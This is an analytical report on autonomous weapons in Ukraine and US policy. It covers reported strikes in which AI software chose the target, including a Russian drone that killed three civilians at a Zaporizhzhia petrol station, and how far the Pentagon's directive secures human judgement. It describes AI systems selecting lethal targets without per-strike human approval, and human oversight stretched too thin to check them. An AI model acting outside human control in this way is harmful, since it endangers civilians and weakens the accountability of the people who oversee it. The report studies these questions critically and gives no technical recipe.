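Jamming led armies to want something better than an ordinary radio link. A fibre-optic cable solves that problem and lets the pilot watch until impact, so jamming doesn't explain why armies would want software to choose targets. The cable doesn't ease the shortage of pilots, though, because every drone still needs one for the whole flight. If fibre-optic drones keep spreading and armies still invest in autonomy, saving labour and reaching distant targets are probably stronger motives than resisting jamming.

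Distance already seems to be the reason Ukraine's Hornet drones use AI to find targets. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them". If nobody confirms each target, a Hornet is as fully autonomous as a Harpy, but it looks for supply trucks, which are much harder to define than a radar signal.

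Bondar and Matt Mande wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia had come closest with the V2U. Later in the same CSIS paper, they say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The statements conflict unless "end-to-end" sets a higher standard than "fully autonomous". For Bondar and Mande, genuine autonomy includes planning a route, navigating without satellites and deciding how to strike. The American definition of an autonomous weapon requires only that it select and attack a target, so a drone could meet that definition and still fall well short of Bondar and Mande's.

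### What has kept software from choosing more targets

Following a marked vehicle is easier than finding the right one, but software had trouble even with following. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. By late 2026, tracking had improved more clearly than recognition. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports that Rob Lee, of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, still saw a significant number of errors in automatic target recognition that December, when Russia was using AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv.

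Decoys make recognition harder. Bondar writes that AI software counters decoys that deceive the human eye, but also that decoys are among the most pressing challenges for such software. Breaking Defense reports that fake rocket launchers and radars regularly fool Russian operators, and that machine vision is even easier to deceive. These claims could all be true at different times, because developers can retrain software on known decoys and camouflage, and the enemy can then create new kinds. Fog, rain, snow and darkness also weaken ordinary cameras and heat sensors, and retraining cannot help when the sensors fail to capture the target.

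The consequences of an error grow with distance. One expert told UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop a fault and threaten friendly forces or civilians. He expected operators to stay involved in the medium term, guiding drones to the right area even if the software then did the searching. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman says in the same article that the software does not understand the situation as an operator does.

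Cost explains the lack of advanced autonomy better than it explains the slow start of terminal guidance. The Institute for the Study of War says that AI which finds targets or coordinates drones needs more computing power, more data and longer tests, and that Ukraine was short of investment, computing power and AI specialists. It expected ordinary FPV drones to remain necessary because they were cheaper and easier to adapt. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 AI-relevant components in Russian unmanned systems, mostly commercial electronics that also have civilian uses. Both armies can buy processors more easily than they can produce software that works in bad weather against an enemy trying to fool it.

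Commanders also want to choose what they hit. The Ukrainian military told Bondar that it wanted as much autonomy as was useful, with people making only the engagement decisions. The Ministry of Defence still said in September 2026 that a human makes the decision to strike. It is hard to tell how much of this is principle and how much is doubt about the software, because both lead to the same policy for now. A commander with few drones and many possible targets also has a practical reason to choose, since software that attacks the first vehicle it recognises may use a drone on an empty truck when an air defence launcher is nearby.

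Ukraine does not require human approval for every kind of target. The Cipher Brief describes a Ukrainian interceptor called Octopus that is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. Its targets, like those of ships' guns, are machines in the air.

### What crews do now

A report reproduced by The Lowdown Blog (2026) shows how the pilot and software divide the work on another interceptor. The software detected the target, a decoy version of the Shahed attack drone, before the pilot did and marked it with a green square on the screen. The pilot flew closer until he could see its shape clearly, then ordered the software to follow it and took his hands off the controls. When the interceptor was close enough, he pressed a button to attack. The pilot no longer had to spot the target or steer precisely, but he still checked what it was and decided whether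 to follow it and whether to attack.

The most direct testimony from pilots who attack ground targets is about range. A pilot in the Kharkiv region with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and said the drone would not have got there without the extra guidance. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* repeats his account from Reuters. Pilots have no obvious reason to praise equipment that doesn't work.

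Pilots who rely on terminal guidance still need flying skill. Bondar's summary says that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, but her more detailed findings are about learning the autonomous functions, which takes less than a day on average. The pilot still has to fly an FPV drone to the target area by hand, and it doesn't stabilise itself as a consumer drone does. Schmidt (2025), the former head of Google and an investor in companies that supply drones to Ukraine, wrote with a co-author that a unit's strength depended on how many skilled operators it had. With guidance, fewer of them may need to be excellent in the last few seconds.

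If crews stop practising flying those seconds themselves, they may also lose the skill, as Hawley warned about Patriot crews. They would still need it if the software lost its target while the link was working and the pilot had to take over.

Terminal guidance has not yet let one person fly many drones. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a typical FPV strike: a pilot for each drone, someone watching sensors and jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Terminal guidance simplifies only part of the pilot's job. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that pilots struggle to control more than five drones at once and predicts that AI could control hundreds. For AI control to save much labour, developers would also have to automate preparation, launch and monitoring for jamming. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, has said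 that one company automated 95% of the interception process, but the system The Lowdown Blog described could not yet launch an interceptor by itself.

Some operators already work away from the front, and Ukraine plans to move more of them because crews are targets. The Cipher Brief writes that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week to a Russian unit called Rubicon. Fedorov has said that Ukraine needs to remove operators from the battlefield, first by letting them control drones from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy. In late 2025, armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while operators controlled them remotely from safe places. Those robots did not choose their own targets, so an army can move people out of danger without making its weapons more autonomous. But operators who are further away depend more on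 a link that the enemy can cut, which makes software that can continue without the link more attractive.

### Does automation leave more room for judgement?

Bondar argues that recognition software relieves tired and stressed soldiers of searching through video, so they can concentrate on more complex decisions. According to The Washington Times, Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, goes further, saying that AI makes war fairer and faster. Their argument is most convincing for a single crew with a single drone, because a pilot who does not have to correct for wind and a delayed signal has more attention left to check whether the vehicle on the screen is the right one.

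A Ukrainian system called Avengers analyses drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people then have to validate. The Cipher Brief argues that exhausted analysts will at some point approve recommendations they can't meaningfully check. Its evidence that this has already happened comes from other wars, including Gaza, where accounts conflict on how long people spent on each target. For Ukraine, it documents a heavy workload but no careless approvals.

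At 12,000 detections a week, a new one arrives every 50 seconds on average. Spending five minutes on each would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 analysts working 40 hours each. The workload could be lighter if Avengers counts the same tank several times, or heavier if checking a camouflaged launcher takes half an hour. As in Gaza, the volume alone doesn't make approval meaningless, but an army that wants automation because it is short of people may not add analysts as detections grow.

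An operator who supervised many drones could have too little time to review each target. If 100 Hornets each found a possible target within half an hour and asked the same person for approval, that person would have an average of 18 seconds for each one. An army could hire more reviewers, delay some attacks or stop requiring approval. Delay is a poor option for drones with limited fuel, especially if they may lose their radio link at any moment. Some drones may not wait for approval. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control, and LB.ua reports that a Russian drone that killed three people at a Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July 2026 had chosen its target itself.

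Incentives affect judgement too. The Washington Times describes a Ukrainian scheme that awards units points for hits, such as six for an enemy soldier and 40 for a destroyed tank, and cites analysts who fear it could make crews less restrained. A crew with time to spare might use it to look more carefully at a doubtful target, or to find another one. Ukraine verifies its strikes in Delta, the military's software for sharing battlefield information, but its published totals count the targets crews hit, not those they looked at and left alone.

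## Reported attacks in which no person chose the target

The best-supported public report of a weapon choosing its own target in combat is the one about the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators recovered computers from drones of the same kind, and people outside the Ukrainian government have seen some of them. The other reports, from Libya in 2020 and from Ukrainian drone makers, rely on what a weapon was able to do or on its makers' word.

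### Libya, 2020

In March 2020, Libya's Turkish-backed Government of National Accord pushed back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, an eastern commander who had been besieging Tripoli. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the account of the retreat that the UN Panel of Experts on Libya gave a year later. The Panel wrote that either armed drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to their operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

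The Panel described how the weapons were programmed, but it did not describe a particular strike in which software picked the target. Its "or" leaves open whether the Kargu-2 or an ordinary piloted drone hit any given convoy, and "remotely engaged" suggests an operator at a distance. A weapon that can attack without a link to an operator can also attack with one, and KPBS (2021) noted that the Kargu-2 has both a manual and an autonomous mode.

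The Panel also didn't establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, as Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out. The matter took up a small part of a 548-page document, and the UN declined to comment on it, according to a news story archived by the AI Incident Database. Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that Ulrike Franke, a drone expert, doubted that the event was new or had caused casualties. Her doubt about its novelty was well founded, since the Harpy had been able to attack without a link for years.

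STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu, described the drone as using machine learning to classify objects and so "select and engage" targets, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. But after the UN report, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). Both statements could be true if software proposed targets and an operator accepted them. STM had a commercial reason to make each statement, so neither helps much in establishing what crews did in Libya.

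### Claims from people who build drones in Ukraine

In October 2023, New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company Saker claimed its Scout, another small quadcopter, had attacked Russian forces without an operator, though only on a small scale. Saker said the software could recognise 64 types of military object. The company was clearer than the UN Panel about whether a person had chosen the targets, but it was selling the drone. Outsiders can't check its claim without a date, a place or a recording.

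A more detailed claim surfaced in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a single test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area and then switched on what he called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the drones cut their own communications link, searched with onboard AI and attacked. If so, the people running the test had decided in advance that the software would take over, and jamming did not force it to.

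Nobody could watch the attacks once the link was gone. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that the evidence of deaths came from piloted drones used to inspect the area afterwards. These could confirm that soldiers had died, but Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, and artillery or other drones might have killed them. The date is also uncertain. SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was the attacker at Chasiv Yar.

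Kokhanovskyy had mixed incentives. A reputation for advanced software is good for a drone company, but he was describing something that Ukrainian policy apparently forbade. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the press conference where he spoke said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, and a story of a successful test might help the case for them. Tom's Hardware describes the current policy as a ban on drones selecting human targets by themselves in the final stage of an attack, while Small Wars Journal describes a ban on any use of AI in that stage. The Small Wars Journal description can't be right as written, because Ukraine openly buys and tests drones with terminal guidance.

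Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* called it the first confirmed death caused by a fully autonomous robot weapon, but the confirmation came from the man who made the claim. Small Wars Journal added the caveat "if confirmed", but it also called this potentially the first publicly reported use against people, which overlooks the earlier report from Libya.

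Nover interviewed Kateryna Bondar of CSIS in 2025, after the supposed test, for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. She said that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine. One secret test wouldn't make her wrong about deployment, but if it did happen, even a specialist with her contacts in Ukraine can miss such tests.

It is also unclear why Ukraine would have run the test only once. According to Tom's Hardware, an academic quoted by New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop was more effective. The ban or fear of hitting Ukrainian troops would explain a single test just as well.

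Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, made a more authoritative claim. He told The New York Times in late July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in recent months. The drones targeted fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian rendering of the newspaper's later report on Zaporizhzhia. Fedorov's account is hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement in September that a human makes the decision to strike, unless the ministry was describing its normal practice and leaving out experiments.

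### The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall nearby and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station, where software would choose the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank. His sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

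Some of the evidence concerns the drone that killed the three people, and some concerns other drones.

| Evidence | From the fatal drone or its group | From other drones | Checked outside Ukraine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No radio signals | Yes, for a group of about six | Not reported | No |
| No antenna | Yes, according to Ukrainian officials | Yes, including wrecks from before 6 July | Not reported |
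| Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer | Yes, according to Ukrainian officials | Yes, in two drones shown to reporters | Yes, but only for the two other drones |
| Terrain images and code listing types of target | Apparently | Not reported | No |

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the newspaper's article. The two drones that reporters saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside them were its products. That is independent evidence about the type of drone, but it doesn't show what was inside the fatal drone.

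It is less clear which drone the readable code came from. Kramer attributes it to the Nvidia chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", which most naturally means the fatal drone. But a working computer is more likely to have come from an unexploded drone, and other summaries refer only to "the module". If investigators read the code on a different drone, they had to assume that the fatal one was running the same software.

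Some items in the table also reveal more than others about who chose the target. Without an antenna, no pilot could have steered the drone or marked a target for it by radio. A fibre-optic drone also doesn't need an antenna and emits no radio signals, and Antena 3 notes that the city is only 14 kilometres from the front. But such a drone carries a spool of cable, which the published accounts don't mention. A drone without an antenna could also follow a preset route to fixed coordinates. Antena 3 acknowledges this but argues that such a drone wouldn't need an Nvidia chip.

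Finding the module in a weapon doesn't establish that the weapon picks its own targets, though Bondar told Kramer that it was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The chip has other uses. A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures of the ground. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found this method in the V2U, a Russian fixed-wing drone with the same Nvidia computer. The terrain images in the Zaporizhzhia module are evidence of the same method. The computer can also run terminal guidance, which an analyst quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* said it did in the V2U. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled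 drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence also found a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile.

The strongest evidence is therefore the code, which reportedly showed that the drone's developers had trained it to recognise and attack propane tanks. A drone that only navigated to coordinates would not need that training. But outsiders have had less chance to check the code than any of the other evidence. The officials who described it belong to a government at war with Russia, and Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose targets autonomously.

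Other Russian tests make the Ukrainian account more plausible. Ukrainian air defence experts told The New York Times that in May 2026 Russia began flying AI-guided Molniyas, which are cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing drones. Russia had started testing self-targeting on the V2U a few months earlier, although some of those tests covered only terminal guidance. Local officials said the drones in Zaporizhzhia had aimed at fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. That pattern could come from software with a short list of targets or from commanders who kept choosing those places.

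Even if the code works as the officials described, the software may not have chosen a target on 6 July, because the drone hit a wall before it reached the station. It may have recognised a tank and failed to get round the building, or it may still have been navigating when it crashed. Investigators inferred the likely target from the drone's training. A recording of what the software detected in its last seconds would show which happened, but no published account includes one.

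### Whether the petrol station was the target

If the Ukrainian account is right, people selected the petrol station and software picked the tank. Whether the attack counts as autonomous then depends on which of the two was "the target".

The Red Cross definition probably covers the attack, because a match between the camera's picture and a general profile of a propane tank would have triggered the strike. It is less clear whether the American definition does, because the tanks at one named station could count as a "specific target group", which would make the drone only semi-autonomous.

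The number of attacks counted as autonomous depends on the definition. Under a loose definition, an attack is autonomous if software chose the object to strike, while a strict one adds the condition that no person had chosen the particular site.

| Attack, if the account of it is accurate | What people chose | What software chose | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance | The vehicle | The path to it | No | No |
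| Zaporizhzhia | The petrol station | The object at the station | Yes | No |
| Ten drones near Chasiv Yar | An area to search | The soldiers or objects in it | Yes | Yes |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

So the best-documented case doesn't meet the strict definition, but a case that depends largely on one man's account does. The strict definition also has no clear limit on how large a site can be. A petrol station is obviously a site and a whole district isn't, but a rail yard or a factory several hundred metres across could be counted either way.

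The loose definition is better for asking how far people have handed over decisions to software, since destroying one object at a petrol station can have very different consequences from destroying another. To ask whether anyone knew roughly where the weapon would strike, the strict definition is better. At Zaporizhzhia somebody did know, and that person chose a place where civilians buy fuel.

Bubynets was not the target under either definition. The drone's developers had apparently trained it to recognise tanks, and no published evidence suggests that it chose her or the two men. An explosive guided by a pilot or by coordinates could have hit the same station with the same result. But a pilot with a working link might have seen people running and turned away, while a drone without an antenna couldn't have received an order to stop.

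Some later accounts dropped these qualifications. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, lists the strike among the earliest "confirmed" cases of AI killing people in war without human supervision. Bondar had made a narrower, conditional claim, that the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Anyone using the database to count incidents would not see that the claim was conditional.

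### What would show who chose

The damage from a strike and any video of it usually look the same whether a person or software selected the target. For example, the Institute for the Study of War notes that footage showed the Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, hitting artillery and rocket launchers, yet in February 2024 Western experts still questioned how automated it was.

Establishing whether a person chose the target is even harder when the weapon has several modes. Wreckage of a Kargu-2 would show that somebody used one, but it might not show which mode the crew had chosen.

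| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the strike | What the weapon hit and how it flew | Who chose the target |
| No antenna, cable or radio signal | Nobody could intervene in flight | Whether people had set the exact target before launch |
| An onboard computer | The drone could process images | Whether it used them to navigate, follow a target or choose one |
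| Readable code | What the software could recognise and attack | Whether that function was on during this flight |
| A flight log with times | When the software locked on, and whether it received a command first | Whether a person entered the target before the log began |
| Orders and testimony from the crew | What people chose before launch | Whether the witnesses are honest and informed |

The best evidence of whether a person chose the target would be the weapon's flight log together with the orders its crew received. The log might show that the software detected three vehicles and ranked them, and that the weapon dived at the second without any command from the ground. The orders would show whether an officer had already picked that vehicle. Either record alone could mislead. For example, a command might be missing from the log because the link failed after a pilot marked the target.

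Investigators will rarely get both. A drone that explodes destroys its computer, so the computers they can examine come disproportionately from drones that failed to explode. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video feeds. The attacker may have better records. Antena 3 reports that Russian forces often fly reconnaissance drones that can film strikes, and Russian engineers presumably know what software they installed. But an attacker accused of killing civilians has little reason to publish this information.

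Software that kept learning after launch would be even harder to check, because the code copied from one drone might differ from the code running on another. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* says neither the ten-drone test nor the Zaporizhzhia strike involved a weapon already adapting to battlefield data.

Ukrainian investigators could still let independent specialists copy the Zaporizhzhia module, record which wreck it came from and run its software on pictures of petrol stations. If the software consistently marked propane tanks without anyone pointing them out, that would be strong evidence that it was built to do this. Investigators would still need a log from the fatal flight to show that it did so on 6 July.

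### Why the number of reports is not a rate

The number of documented cases depends on how often investigators find readable evidence as well as on how often the attacks happen. Suppose that two armies use autonomous drones and that the figures below are true. (They are invented.)

| | Army A | Army B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in which software chose the target | 2,000 | 100 |
| Share that leave a computer intact | 5% | 20% |
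| Share of those computers that investigators find and can read | 2% | 10% |
| Documented cases | 2 | 2 |

Army A used autonomous weapons 20 times as often, but a researcher who counted documented cases would think the armies were equal.

Many such attacks could go unnoticed in Ukraine. If software had chosen the target in one in a thousand of the drone strikes that the Ministry of Defence verified in August 2026, that would have been about 250 strikes in a month, far more than the handful of cases publicly described since 2020. There is no evidence that this happened, and official policy would forbid it. But the verified total records only what Ukrainian drones hit, so it would be the same either way.

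Researchers would also have to agree on whether to count incidents, drones or deaths. The July attack in Zaporizhzhia involved about six drones and killed three people. The test near Chasiv Yar involved ten drones, and the number of deaths is unknown.

A trend in reports is not a reliable guide to the trend in attacks. Including Crimea and Russia's wider tests, four of the claims described here became public in 2026 or concern attacks that year, compared with one each from 2021 and 2023. Attacks may really have increased, which would fit the cheaper computers and better software in Ukraine. The rise may also reflect more journalists looking, or a Russian decision to leave a computer unencrypted. If Russia starts encrypting the modules, documented cases could fall even as attacks increase.

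## What government rules have restrained

Ukraine apparently forbids its drones to pick human targets by themselves in the final stage of an attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, American policy prohibits neither the development nor the use of lethal autonomous weapons, although journalists often report a similar ban. Directive 3000.09 instead governs how the Pentagon designs, tests and approves these weapons.

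The directive dates from 2012, so it can't explain most of the earlier pattern. Navies had been buying supervised guns since about 1980, and the US Navy retired the anti-ship Tomahawk about twenty years before the directive. But rules may still have made moving toward greater autonomy more expensive, slower or more embarrassing.

### What the directive requires

The central requirement is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is a flexible term, according to a 2018 American government paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, and its meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Judgement covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon and doesn't require manual control, so a commander who sends a radar-hunting munition into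 an area could meet the standard without seeing any of its targets.

This flexibility lets one sentence cover both a ship's gun and a Harpy, but it also means a designer can't tell from the sentence how much judgement is enough.

Other duties in the Department of Defense's text are more concrete:

- Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
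- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. Otherwise it must stop or ask the operator for more input. (A weapon with no radio link can only stop.)
- Its controls must show trained operators what the weapon will do, what they have to do and whether the system is working properly.
- The armed services must certify that operators have had training, and must teach them the limits of the weapon's autonomy.
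- After the weapon enters service, the service that owns it must watch for changes that call for new tests.

Several of these duties address problems that Patriot and Aegis crews had, but they may not help crews much in practice. Patriot operators were certified in 2003, and Hawley thought that the Army's focus on certification was part of the problem. The revised directive had been in effect for almost two years in December 2024, but it didn't help the crew of the Gettysburg, who didn't know that their identification system had failed. That was not necessarily a breach, since Aegis is decades older than the directive and the identification equipment may fall outside it.

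The directive also sets no limit on how many targets one person may supervise and no minimum time for a decision. It allows for some mistakes, since it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives.

### Who conducts the senior review

Every weapon needs a legal review and tests. Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of all three members of a senior panel before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The third member is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this process in cases of urgent military need.

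At the first review, the officials check the design, the test plans, the risk to anything that isn't a target, and a preliminary legal opinion. At the second, they check that the tests and training have worked and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. Formal development starts fairly late, often after a preliminary design review, so engineers can do a lot of research without approval at this level.

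The table applies the rules to some new American weapons, all of them hypothetical.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic gun that shoots at missiles to defend a crewed ship, with an operator watching | No | Supervised, and its targets are objects |
| The same gun defending an uncrewed boat | No | A separate exemption covers the supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vessels |
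| Sentry gun that fires automatically at people, with a guard watching | Yes | Its targets are people |
| Drone that follows a vehicle a pilot has marked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that looks for any supply truck in a district | Yes | A type of vehicle is not a "specific target group" |
| Radio beam that automatically stalls boat engines | No | Non-lethal, and its targets are objects |

The exemption for defending bases and crewed ships or vehicles covers only "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave a supervisor the least time to notice a mistake. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon that gives an officer four seconds to veto a shot meets this definition only if one wrong shot is acceptable. The exemption is therefore easier to justify by the nature of the targets and the danger to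 the crew than by the quality of supervision.

Commanders can't avoid the review by buying an exempt weapon and using it in a way the exemption doesn't cover. A commander who wanted a base's anti-rocket gun to fire automatically at people would need specific approval.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from two additional reviews only if nobody intends them to work autonomously in any mode, so a manufacturer that offers an autonomous mode exposes its customer to those reviews. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that only doctrine and policy keep some weapons in the semi-autonomous class. If he is right, the rules restrain how armed forces use these weapons, but a new order could remove that restraint without any change to the hardware.

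### How many weapons have gone through it

According to public statements, no weapon needed the directive's senior review in its first decade. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019 that none had needed it. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full process.

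After the 2023 revision, officials stopped giving details about weapon reviews. One told a briefing for campaigners that he couldn't comment on individual weapons, Human Rights Watch (2023) reports. Another told DefenseScoop in August 2023 that the Pentagon had "started that process" of review, but that the details were classified. This suggests that at least one weapon was under review by then, but doesn't show whether anyone approved it.

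Two laws should give Congress more information about lethal autonomous weapons than the public has. A law for fiscal year 2025 requires the defense secretary to report to Congress every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons. A later law, whose text the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, requires the secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason. The Congressional Research Service wrote that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them.

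No weapon reached the review in those ten years, so the review itself can't have blocked any. The services may have avoided proposing weapons that would need a review, but they may also have had no interest in such weapons or have kept their work at the research stage.

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued in 2023 that the directive could make it easier to develop autonomous weapons instead of controlling them. The review procedure does tell developers how to get a weapon approved, but there is no sign that anybody used it before 2023. Breaking Defense quotes Horowitz as calling the 2023 revision "not a major policy change", and Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, likewise wrote for the Pentagon that the core of the directive was the same. If the number of reviews rose after 2023, demand for the weapons is therefore a more likely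 reason than looser rules.

### The American changes of 2026

The Joint Staff approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and contains a warning that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also contains cautions against relying too much on AI and a statement that AI needs "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it provides none.

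Such doctrine describes how the military expects to fight. It does not exempt a weapon from the directive, so a service that wanted one of these future systems would still have needed the senior review.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The directive does not require a human in the loop, as War on the Rocks pointed out, so the first claim describes a practice rather than a rule. The second is true only if "AI technologies" excludes older software such as that in the Phalanx gun. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the 2023 revision, named the Phalanx among the autonomous systems the Pentagon had been using for decades. The official was probably thinking of newer tools such as Maven, which commanders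 used in the war against Iran.

On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed schedule for revision.

The memorandum doesn't specify what the new rules on human judgement should be. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it as needed. A weapon that flies beyond radio contact fits that definition poorly, unless correcting the software before the next mission is enough. The Pentagon could therefore write a permissive directive or a fairly strict one and claim to have followed the memorandum.

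Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to warn the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about a hasty rewrite (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the new version sped up fielding, shortened tests or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. His colleague Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026). Which weapons such a provision would rule out depends on whether a commander can exercise that authority in advance, by choosing the area and the type of target.

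The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no updated directive had appeared in public by early December. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because it is required to tell only the defence committees in Congress about any change, which it must do within 30 days.

Hegseth announced on 30 September that he wanted a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the command is to reach an initial capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress is uncertain.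 According to the memo Vincent obtained, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

The command's stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, which could include remotely piloted ones, although its name suggests weapons that choose their own targets. The command may matter more for the people who operate these systems. Under the memo, its team had to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December. Hawley complained that the Army moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became proficient. A separate career could keep drone operators in place for longer. It would also remove one obstacle to adoption in Horowitz's theory, the need to reorganise around a new weapon.

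Oversight has not grown to match. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey that GAO published in October. It covered officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their project in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. As of February, the division that helps teach staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

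These findings don't establish that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because the principles GAO asked about come from a 2021 memo, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. But the directive requires monitoring and consistency with similar principles, so the same shortage of staff and expertise could weaken the directive's effect too.

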